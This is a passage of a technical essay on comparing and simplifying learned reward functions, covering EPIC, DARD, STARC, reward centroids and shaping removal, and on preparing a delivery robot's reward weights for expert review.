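The last term of EPIC's formula subtracts the same amount from every step. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, a 2022 paper that uses EPIC to match a robot's skills to new tasks, notes that this term can be left out because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. Leaving it out is fine when computing a distance but not when making a table for people to read, because every entry for the twin would then be 0.45 higher than the same entry for the original.

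The term can also change which route is best when the agent doesn't discount and routes differ in length. This is because subtracting a constant from every step is a kind of shaping if γ is below 1, but not if γ = 1.

### Steps that can't happen

EPIC's averages cover every pair of states, including pairs that no single step can connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis et al., 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward will return some number for this step, but the number is likely to be arbitrary because the training data contain no similar steps.

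Suppose the lab has no room to wait, so every action there takes the robot back to the office and the step from lab to lab is impossible. If the learned reward happens to give that step 0, the canonical values of the other steps stay the same. If it gives that step −20, the canonical values are −3.4 for a delivery, 3.4 for waiting in the office and 15.4 for the trip back. The robot would still shuttle between the rooms, because EPIC has only added a different shaping term. But a reader would now see a penalty on deliveries that comes only from the reward given to an impossible step.

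Missing data also distort canonical rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 possible steps if the agent can jump anywhere, but fewer than 400 if it can move only to a neighbouring cell. They also simulated eight states in which every step earned 1 plus random shaping, so the canonical value of any step should have been 0. The computed value was always 0 when the sample included every step, but its standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

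Wulfe and colleagues' remedy, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the steps. It replaces EPIC's formula with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′. The result is still the same for a reward and its shaped twin. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, DARD's distances predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC's did.

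Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that the last average is still a weak point. It pairs S′ with S″, although S″ follows from s′, not S′. For example, when the robot waits in the office, S′ and S″ can both be the lab, and the formula then includes the reward for the impossible step from lab to lab.

Skalse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that DARD's output may not be equivalent to its input. The last average depends on s and s′ together, which no shaping term can do. They leave open whether the two rewards always rank policies in the same order, but in the lab without waiting space the rankings differ. With −20 on the impossible step, and S′ and S″ drawn independently, DARD gives 3.4 for waiting in the office, 2.0 for a delivery and 0 for the trip back. Waiting forever is worth 34 and shuttling about 10.5, so a robot with this reward would never deliver anything. DARD can still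 be a useful measure of distance, but its transformed reward isn't a canonical form, and showing it to a reviewer as the robot's reward could mislead them.

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a longer formula that, like EPIC, cancels potentials exactly. It takes most of its averages over consecutive steps in the data and adds four more averages to cancel the leftover potentials. It is less affected by missing steps than EPIC or DARD, but like them it needs some state pairs that the data may lack.

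### STARC allows a family of forms

Skalse and colleagues' Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a recipe with three ingredients: a canonicalization function, a norm (a measure of a reward's overall size) to divide by, and a distance. One of their canonicalization functions, *Value-Adjusted Levelling* (VAL), starts from any fixed policy π. Let V(s) be the average return from state s when the agent follows π under the reward R. Then

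c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where S′ is the state that action a leads to. Taking the average over S′ removes S′-redistribution, because all the rewards that differ in this way have the same average. It also removes the influence of impossible steps, since they have a probability of zero. The other two terms are shaping with V as the potential. If somebody has already shaped R with a potential Φ, then V(s) is lower by exactly Φ(s), and the changes cancel.

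Each entry is how much the agent gains or loses by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. In the two-room example, let π choose at random between staying and moving. V is then 11 in the office and 9 in the lab, so a delivery gets 4 + 0.9 × 9 − 11 = 1.1. All four values match EPIC's, but only because a random action in this example is equally likely to lead to either room. When the robot can't wait in the lab, VAL gives about −1.4 for waiting in the office, 1.4 for a delivery and 0 for the trip back, whatever the learned reward is for the impossible step.

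Another canonicalization function picks the smallest reward in each set of equivalent ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly one reward is smallest if size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, optionally with a weight for each entry. The rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from zero form a subspace, and the method keeps only the part of R at right angles to it.

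Dividing the canonical reward by its norm removes the scale. The VAL table for the two rooms has a norm of about 2.01, so division turns ±1.1 into ±0.55 and ±0.9 into ±0.45. A reward with 8 for each delivery would have a canonical table twice as large, but division would give the same numbers. If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, the method leaves it unchanged.

The point of all this is a guarantee about behaviour. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under R₁, let J₂(π) be the same under R₂, and suppose that R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. For any STARC distance d, there is a constant U, the same for all pairs of rewards in the environment, such that

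J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the *regret*, which is the return the agent loses under R₁ by switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the range of returns possible under R₁, so the guarantee limits the regret as a fraction of that range. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for some pair of policies, the regret is at least as large as a bound of the same form with a different constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

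Gleave and colleagues had proved an upper bound for EPIC, but of a different kind. The loss from following the policy that is optimal for R_B instead of the one that is optimal for R_A is at most

16K × ‖R_A‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where K is smaller when the coverage distribution resembles the steps that the two policies take. Their bound holds even in environments that the analyst has never seen, which STARC's doesn't. Skalse and colleagues object to measuring the loss against ‖R_A‖₂, the overall size of the reward, because this can be enormous even when very little is at stake.

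Suppose that in the lab without waiting space, one learned reward gives 4 for a delivery and another gives −4, and both give 100 for the impossible step from lab to lab. A robot with the first reward would deliver forever, and one with the second would never leave the office. But the 100 dominates all of EPIC's averages, and the distance between the canonical rewards over the three possible steps is only about 0.03. VAL ignores the 100, and its canonical forms of the two rewards are exact opposites.

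Skalse and colleagues also compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. With the usual norm, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. Changing the norm raised VAL's correlation to 0.873 in one case and lowered EPIC's to 0.052 in another.

Larger environments are harder because the analyst has to estimate V and the norms from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the distance between a reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The distance to the reversed reward was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise that accumulates instead of cancelling, and note that the estimates still put the test rewards in the right order. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V can take nearly as much computation as training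 a policy, and researchers compare rewards directly to avoid that training.

### One reward, several canonical tables

A canonicalization maps equivalent rewards to the same output, but analysts who choose different canonicalizations will still get different tables. The top row below is the original two-room reward, and each of the other rows is a correct canonical form of it. All the rows lead to the same choices.

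| Form | Office to office | Office to lab | Lab to office | Lab to lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| EPIC, rooms equally likely | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| EPIC, lab 90% likely | −0.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| VAL, random policy | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| VAL, policy that always moves | −2.1 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 |
| VAL, policy that always stays | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest norm | −1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

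If the analyst takes EPIC's state distribution from data in which the robot is nearly always in the lab, returning to the office looks like the purpose of the job. If VAL's reference policy already behaves optimally, deliveries get zero reward and the reward seems only to penalize standing still. If the reference policy never moves, VAL happens to return the original reward.

Economics has a close counterpart to the reference policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes a family of normalizations that fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. (Economists call this "normalization" even though it removes shaping, not scale.) Two special cases are fixing the reward of one anchor action, where the policy always takes that action, and making the rewards in each state sum to zero, where the policy picks all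 actions equally often. VAL's entries in each state also average zero under its reference policy. For rewards that depend on the state and action, VAL with a policy that always stays is therefore the same as assuming that staying has zero reward, and VAL with a uniformly random policy is the same as the sum-to-zero rule.

The difference between a canonical form and an identifying assumption is therefore mostly one of interpretation. An economist who sets the value of doing nothing to zero may believe that it really is zero, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such choices often have a substantive meaning. Its examples include John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine, and a normalization estimated from a separate set of recorded outcomes. An analyst who runs VAL with a random policy does the same arithmetic but usually has no such belief,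 and so has no reason to read the numbers as what the agent wants.

Using the wrong discount factor is worse than an odd choice of distribution, because the tables no longer match. Suppose the analyst canonicalizes the original and its twin with γ = 0.5, although the shaping used 0.9. With both rooms equally likely, EPIC gives 1.5 for a delivery in the original and −0.5 in the twin, so the reader would see two different robots. VAL and the smallest-norm form also depend on the dynamics. If the environment changes, these forms change too, and rewards that shared a form may no longer do so.

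The coverage distribution affects how much each difference between two canonical tables counts toward the EPIC distance, but not the tables themselves. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this. It matched the true reward in a maze task except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 on steps taken by an expert and 0.017 on steps taken at random, because neither policy visited the spot often. On a mixture of expert and random steps, it was 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

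The same experiment included two rewards from adversarial IRL, which tries to separate a reward from its shaping during the fit. On random steps, the state-only reward was 0.57 from the true reward, and the one that also depended on the action was 0.78 away, further than an uncorrelated reward would be. Gleave and colleagues found that the policies trained alongside these rewards had performed reasonably well, so the errors were mostly on steps those policies didn't take. EPIC removes shaping after the fit, which made the errors measurable but didn't correct them.

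### Averaging over every reward that fits

Another way to choose a representative is to average all the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose this for analysts who want to plan in a new environment but know only how an expert behaved in an old one. The *feasible set* contains every reward that could explain the expert's behaviour. Picking one arbitrarily is optimistic, and preparing for the worst of them can be too cautious, so they suggest the policy that does best on average across the set.

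A policy's return is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, so its average return over many candidate rewards equals its return under the average reward. The planner therefore needs only the average reward, called the *centroid*.

The feasible set is unbounded because one can always add more shaping, so the average has no definite value until the analyst bounds the set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1 and weighting all such rewards equally favors some policies by making them optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others. They instead bound the long-run value of each state and how far the value of each action differs from it. These bounds give equal weight to all the policies that the expert might have followed.

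After harmless rescaling, the centroids have simple formulas:

| Assumed demonstrator | Centroid for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, 0 if not |
| Boltzmann-noisy, with a bonus for randomness | log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann-noisy, without the bonus | log of π(a given s) divided by the probability of the likeliest action |

The first row applies to the states that the expert visited, and the other two assume that it visited all of them. For the two-room robot, a perfectly optimal expert always moves, so the centroid is 1 for both trips and 0 for waiting in either room. The centroid would be the same if the robot earned its 4 on the way back. It makes the expert's actions optimal, but it discards everything that distinguishes the rewards that do so, including all trade-offs.

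The formula log π is the reward from the first section that merely restates the behaviour. That makes it a reasonable basis for planning when nothing else is known, but it does little to explain why the robot chose B. Similarly, in Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, policies planned with the centroid still tried to repeat the expert's commands as much as possible in a grid where each direction command moved the agent the opposite way.

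### Canonical rewards and the people who read them

EPIC, DARD and STARC were designed to measure distances between rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli developed their canonical form for planning. None of these canonical forms was designed for people to read, and their outputs can be very long. In a building with 100 cells and four actions, VAL produces 400 numbers, and EPIC produces 40,000, one for each combination of cell, action and next cell. A linear reward with four weights may be ambiguous, but a reviewer can read all of it.

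A distance between rewards can still help even if nobody reads the tables. Gleave and colleagues suggest using it to group rewards learned by different methods or from different data when the true reward is unknown. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be right because several methods produced it. An expert could then examine one reward from each group instead of all of them. But if every method relies on the same faulty assumption or the same collinear features, the largest group could easily be wrong.

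With linear rewards, we can avoid the huge table. VAL is linear, so canonicalizing w·φ gives the same result as canonicalizing each feature separately and keeping the weights. Each canonical feature then measures how much more of the original feature an action leads to than the reference policy would. The formula also works for the delivery robot's undiscounted trips, as long as the reference policy always reaches the goal.

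Suppose that policy goes straight to the goal from wherever the robot is, so it takes route A from the starting position. The canonical features along route B then add up to 4 extra metres, 4 extra seconds, 2 fewer close passes and no extra progress. Canonical progress is zero on every step, so the +5 weight on progress in W2 has no effect and the analyst can delete it.

Canonicalization leaves the weights of −3 on metres and +2 on seconds in place. If the robot can wait, a correct canonicalization has to preserve them, even though the data never supported them. If it can't wait or change its speed, metres and seconds are as collinear after canonicalization as before, so even a unique canonical reward can have more than one list of weights.

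## Preparing weights for expert review

An analyst who wants people to read a reward can search through its equivalent versions for the one that is easiest to follow. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, set this up as an optimization problem. Given a learned reward R, they look for

R′ = the reward with the lowest cost J among all those equivalent to R

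where J measures how hard a reward is to read. EPIC and STARC remove shaping with a fixed formula, whatever the result looks like. Here the analyst first decides what makes a reward readable, then keeps the version that does best.

Jenner and Gleave count two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping, so they search over potentials:

minimize J(R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) over all Φ

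In a small environment, Φ can be a table with one number per state. In a larger one, it is usually a small neural network trained by gradient descent. The search uses only R's output for each step, so R can be any kind of model. The search leaves the reward scale unchanged because a plot can show rewards of any size.

They try two costs, each averaged over a sample of steps:

J_sparse = average of f(R(s, a, s′))

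J_smooth = average of f(reward of one step − reward of the next step)

Here f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). A low J_sparse means that most steps have a reward near zero, so the reader can concentrate on the few that matter. A low J_smooth means that the reward changes gradually, so the reader can follow its trend. A reward can be readable for either of these reasons or another, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people the best version under each cost.

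The two-room robot from the previous section shows how the search works. Its shaped reward gives −5 for a delivery, 10 for the trip back and 1 for waiting in the lab. With the logarithmic J_sparse and all four steps counted equally, the best potential turns this back into 4 for a delivery and 0 for every other step. With |x|, several versions tie. One of them gives 0 for a delivery and penalizes waiting by about 2.1 in one room and 1.9 in the other, so the sizes still add up to 4. The logarithm breaks the tie because it scores one large reward as sparser than two medium ones. In Jenner and Gleave's tests, the choice between |x| and the logarithm made little difference.

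The right cost also depends on what the reader will see. On route A, W1 gives a reward of −1 for eight of the steps and −4 for the two with a close pass. Adding a weight of +1 on progress changes these to 0 and −3, the sparsest rewards that any weight on progress can produce on this route. But a reader of the weights would find W1 simpler because it has one fewer nonzero weight. Jenner and Gleave recommend sparse rewards for displays of individual steps and suggest sparse features for displays such as saliency maps. A list of weights is more like a saliency map, so the analyst should set the weight on progress to zero.

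### Shaped rewards and learned rewards

The first tests used a 10 × 10 grid in which only the goal square earned a reward. Jenner and Gleave disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, including a random potential, and each time the search returned a reward close to the simple original. The search also worked on a non-sparse reward for following a diagonal path to the goal.

Rewards learned from data were much harder to simplify. In the same grids, the rewards learned from simulated preferences stayed very noisy, though the goal became somewhat easier to see. The rewards learned by adversarial IRL were even further from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference.

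The third set of tests used mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. There are infinitely many possible steps, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during expert runs. They learned one reward from preferences based on the true reward and another from preferences based on a shaped version, to imitate people who reward gradual progress. The search made both plots simpler, especially the second, but neither became clean.

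We can think of a learned reward as the true reward plus shaping and error. The search can cancel the shaping, but the error stays unless it happens to have the form of a shaping term. To check that the search wasn't causing the remaining noise, Jenner and Gleave applied it to shaped versions of the *true* mountain-car reward. With two simple kinds of shaping, it recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant. They conclude that the noise left in the learned rewards is probably real error.

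That seems right for these tests, where the true reward was known to be simple. With real demonstrators, what remains could also be a complicated preference or shaping that the search missed. With a third, more complex kind of shaping, the search simplified the true reward but didn't fully recover it. An analyst should therefore investigate what remains before calling it a mistake, and shouldn't smooth it away to make the plot look better.

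There is little evidence that the method helps readers, because Jenner and Gleave judged the plots themselves and ran no user study. This hardly matters for the shaped grids, where the improvement is obvious, but the claim that the mountain-car rewards are easier to understand depends on their own judgment.

### Simplicity as a claim about the demonstrator

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* also looks for a simple reward, but for a different purpose. It studies agents whose goals change over time, such as one that explores a grid, then looks for water, then goes home. If the reward can change at every moment, infinitely many reward sequences explain the same behaviour. One of the paper's algorithms picks a sequence with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour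 in it. A second method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible.

In one test, the true reward changed five times in 50 steps. The first algorithm found all five changes when given either the agent's exact policy or 8 million recorded trajectories. It found 3.5 on average with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. It never found more changes than there were. A reviewer who sees an inferred reward that changes once might therefore conclude that the agent's goals were fairly stable, when there was too little data to show the other changes.

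Jenner and Gleave's search only changes how a reward looks, because the shaped versions lead to the same choices in every environment. In *Efficient Reward Identification*, each reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state, so two rewards that agree in one grid can disagree in another. Choosing the simpler one is therefore a guess about what the agent wants. The guess worked in the paper's simulations. A reward learned with the second method in an open grid scored −1.252 on a measure of likelihood in a grid with walls, where the true reward scored −1.250 and two earlier methods scored −1.324 and −1.355. But the true reward in that test did consist of two features, and nobody can check whether a human demonstrator's reward is that simple.

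### Safe and unsafe simplification

Suppose an analyst wants to clean up W2 = (−3, +2, −3, +5) before showing it to a building manager. The analyst first deletes the +5 on progress, which is safe in every environment where the robot's trips end at the goal.

The analyst has to check that the feature is a difference in potential, since many bonuses only resemble shaping. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 had included some form of shaping in their hand-written rewards. One of these rewards penalized changing lanes. No potential produces that penalty, because a car that changes lanes and then changes back is penalized twice despite ending up where it started, so deleting the penalty would change how the car drives.

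That leaves (−3, +2, −3, 0), which still has a positive weight on seconds. An obvious way to fix this is to project out the null direction v = (1, −1, 0, 0), along which the data can't distinguish between lists:

w − (w·v / v·v) v

For W2, w·v is −5 and v·v is 2, so we add 2.5 to metres and subtract 2.5 from seconds. For W1, w·v is 1, so we subtract 0.5 from metres and add 0.5 to seconds. Both lists become (−0.5, −0.5, −3, 0).

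The two lists that seemed to disagree are now identical, all the signs are sensible, and every prediction about the observed routes is the same as before. But the new list values option C, in which the robot waits for the people to move, at −12.5 and route B at −14, so the robot would wait 82% of the time, although it prefers route B under W1.

Like a penalty on large weights, the projection depends on the units. With time in minutes, it puts nearly all the weight on metres, and the robot would wait 98% of the time. The data contain no information about waiting, and the projection fills in a number that comes from the choice of units. A reviewer could not tell this from the list.

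| What the analyst removes | Where the choices stay the same | What to do before a review |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Every environment, if the potential is zero wherever trips can end | Remove it and record that |
| Overall scale | Every environment, if β changes to compensate | Choose a unit and state it |
| S′-redistribution | Environments with the same dynamics | Remove it only if the reward will stay in such environments |
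| A null direction of the data | Choices like those in the data | Keep it and show how far the weights could move |

Similarly, Jenner and Gleave would allow S′-redistribution for a reward that people will use in only one task with fixed dynamics, but they leave it out of their own method so that the simplified reward also works elsewhere.

The analyst can avoid the guess by replacing metres and seconds with seconds spent moving and seconds spent standing still, and leaving the weight on standing still blank.

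### What to put on a review sheet

The analyst could give the expert a short review sheet instead of a raw list of weights. Nobody appears to have tested the version described here, so the case for each item rests on the errors it would prevent.

The sheet should begin with the units of every feature and any normalization of the weights. Without them, a reader can't work out a trade-off from the weights. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds can also reverse the order of the weights.

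The sheet also needs the *assumed β and discount factor*. The sizes of the weights and the widths of their error bars both depend on β. The discount factor determines what counts as shaping, so removing shaping with the wrong discount factor will leave some behind. Knox and colleagues treat a missing discount factor, time step or termination condition as a warning sign in published rewards. Termination conditions belong on the sheet too, because a weight on progress is harmless only if trips end at the goal.

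The next item is the *combinations of weights that the data fix*, which are the part of the reward that an expert can reasonably treat as a finding. If c lists the multipliers in a combination, the data fix c·w exactly when c·v = 0 for every null direction v. The sum of the weights on metres and seconds has c = (1, 1, 0, 0), and c·v = 1 − 1 = 0, so the data fix it. The weight on seconds alone has c = (0, 1, 0, 0), and c·v = −1, so the data don't fix it.

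For every other weight, the sheet should give a *range*. If ŵ is the fitted list, the ends of the range are the smallest and largest values that the weight takes among all lists w with

Dw = Dŵ

With finite data, the analyst would also include lists that fit almost as well. For the robot whose speed varied slightly from floor to floor, the sheet would show that the weights on metres and seconds add up to −1, give or take 0.2, while the weight on seconds alone could be anywhere from −3.2 to +1.2. If a range is narrow only because the analyst ruled out positive weights, the analyst should note this on the sheet, since the reviewer may otherwise think the sign was inferred from the data.

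Knox and colleagues check for *redundant attributes*, features that measure the same outcome, and advise removing the redundancy. That is good advice for someone designing a reward, who knows which feature they had in mind, but an analyst of a learned reward lacks that knowledge. Deleting the seconds feature because metres already cover it would produce W3, under which the robot waits forever.

*Trade-offs in natural units* let experts use what they know. A manager may have no opinion about a weight of −3, but she can judge whether it is worth walking three seconds further to avoid brushing past someone. Knox and colleagues propose a related test for driving rewards. They find the level of risk at which two options have equal expected reward, then compare it with a level people find acceptable.

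The sheet should also show several versions of the reward side by side, so that nobody mistakes one list for the only answer. It should separate shaped versions from versions that agree only on the data. Shaped versions are equivalent everywhere, so seeing two of them teaches a reader which differences to ignore. Versions that agree only on the data are rival hypotheses, and the reviewer's job is to choose between them.

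*REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) tested the second kind in simulation. In one example, a driver always stops for a person walking dogs, but the recorded drives don't show whether the driver is stopping for the person, the dogs, either one or any object at all. The method shows someone how much each feature contributes to the learned reward. If they reject that explanation, it shows them explanations from other rewards that fit the drives, and they pick the better one.

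| Explanation shown in the dog-walking task | Average reward in new situations |
|---|---|
| None (learning from ranked demonstrations only) | −6.1 |
| Weights with their signs | −2.6 |
| Sizes of the weights without signs | −13.5 |
| Best possible | −2.6 |

Showing the weights with their signs solved the problem completely, but showing only their sizes was worse than giving no explanation. A sheet that reports only percentages of importance could therefore do harm. Across the five tasks, adding demonstrations eventually stopped helping because the extra ones contained no new kinds of situation.

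These results came from simulated people who always gave accurate feedback and compared features directly with what they wanted. For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues assume that a person prefers the list whose direction is closer to their own weights, by cosine similarity. This would work badly for an unprepared list. The list (0, −1, −3, −5) differs from W1 only by shaping, but its similarity to W1 is 0.53, while W3, which would have the robot wait for an hour, has a similarity of 0.90. Removing the weight on progress makes the first list identical to W1, so it would be preferred to W3. Analysts should therefore remove shaping before they ask anyone to choose between candidates.

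The last item is a set of *predicted choices in cases that separate the candidates*. Sanneman and Shah note that people may understand every weight and still be unable to work out what plan follows from them. The algebra used to find the fixed combinations can also find useful cases. If d is the difference in feature totals between two options, the candidates differ on how much better one option is exactly when d·v isn't zero for some null direction v. For routes A and B it is zero, so asking about them wouldn't separate the candidates. For option C and route B, d = (−4, 1, 0, 0) and d·v = −5, so the candidates do differ.

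Merker and colleagues also use the variation in each feature between demonstrations to decide what to ask about. Features that people control carefully vary little, while those they neglect or don't care about vary widely. Their system compares the observed variation with simulated examples of both kinds, then asks about the features that seem neglected. But it treats the features' variances as independent. Metres and seconds always vary together in the robot's data, so this test would flag both or neither. It wouldn't reveal that the data can't distinguish them, so the analyst still has to look for null directions.

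*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons instead of demonstrations. In its user study, people answered 10 questions about a coffee-carrying robot's movements in each of two tasks. The robot's initial information left out the laptop in one task and the human in the other. The study examines the choice of questions separately from the explanation that accompanies them. This distinction is also useful for a review sheet, because a well-chosen case may be informative even if the reviewer doesn't know why the analyst chose it.

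### The sheet for the delivery robot

Suppose the analyst has W2 and the original data, in which the robot always moves at 1 metre per second. The sheet for the building manager could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Units | Metres, seconds and number of people passed closely; weights not normalized |
| Assumptions | β = 1, no discounting, steps of one second, trips end only at the goal |
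| Removed | +5 on progress, which adds 50 to every route |
| Fixed by the data | −1 for each second of travel at 1 metre per second; −3 for each close pass |
| Not fixed | How the −1 divides between metres and seconds; each weight lies between −1 and 0 if neither can be positive |
| Trade-off when travelling | 3 extra seconds to avoid one close pass |
| Trade-off when waiting | At least 3 seconds to avoid one close pass, with no upper limit |

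Below it would come the candidates and the choices they predict:

| Metres | Seconds | People | Chooses B over A | Chooses B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 88% | 73% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 88% | 18% |
| −1 | 0 | −3 | 88% | 2% |

The manager can now see where her knowledge would help. The candidates all agree about the detour around two people, but they disagree about waiting. If w is the weight on seconds, option C's lead over route B is 4 + 5w. If the robot prefers to go round, w must be below −0.8, which rules out the second and third candidates. That one answer narrows the possible values of w from between −1 and 0 to between −1 and −0.8. The percentages all assume that β is 1, but β doesn't affect which option comes out ahead.

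The manager's answer narrows the range only if it describes the demonstrator's preferences. If she guided the robot by hand when the analyst recorded the data, her answer is more evidence about those preferences. If someone else did, she may be describing what the robot should do rather than what the demonstrator wanted. The analyst should therefore ask her about each separately. If her two answers differ, the reward may accurately describe behaviour that she doesn't want.

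### Showing behaviour instead of weights

One might object that reviewers should never see weights. Rewards with very different weights can lead to the same behaviour, which is what people care about and know how to judge. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the behaviour of a trained policy as an alternative to rewriting the reward for readers.

Some people like to judge behaviour. In Merker and colleagues' study, one participant who preferred watching the robot's movement found it easier to make a small correction to an existing path. Average workload was about the same whether people watched the movement (28.3 out of 100) or heard which feature the robot was unsure about (25.6). However, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* reports that a full list of weights adds to readers' workload.

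But judging a reward only by the behaviour it produces has several weaknesses. Jenner and Gleave point out that training a policy can take a lot of compute, and that if the policy behaves badly, either the reward or the training could be at fault. They also note that people often want a reward to work in new environments, and training and watching a policy in all of them is rarely feasible.

Ordinary behaviour also doesn't reveal the errors that matter most here. A manager who watched robots with W1, W2 and W3 choose between routes A and B would see all three make the same choice. She needs to see option C, and the analyst knows to include it only after examining the weights and finding the null direction. The analyst therefore needs the weights, even if the reviewer could perhaps do without them.

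The objection justifies putting the predicted choices at the top of the sheet and leaving off the raw fitted list, but it doesn't justify leaving out the trade-offs and ranges. Suppose the manager sees a simulated robot stand in a corridor for an hour. She can tell something is wrong, but the cause might be a missing penalty on time, an enormous penalty on close passes or a failure in training. If the sheet also shows that the weight on close passes is −3 and the weight on seconds could be anywhere from −1 to 0, she and the analyst know which number to question first.
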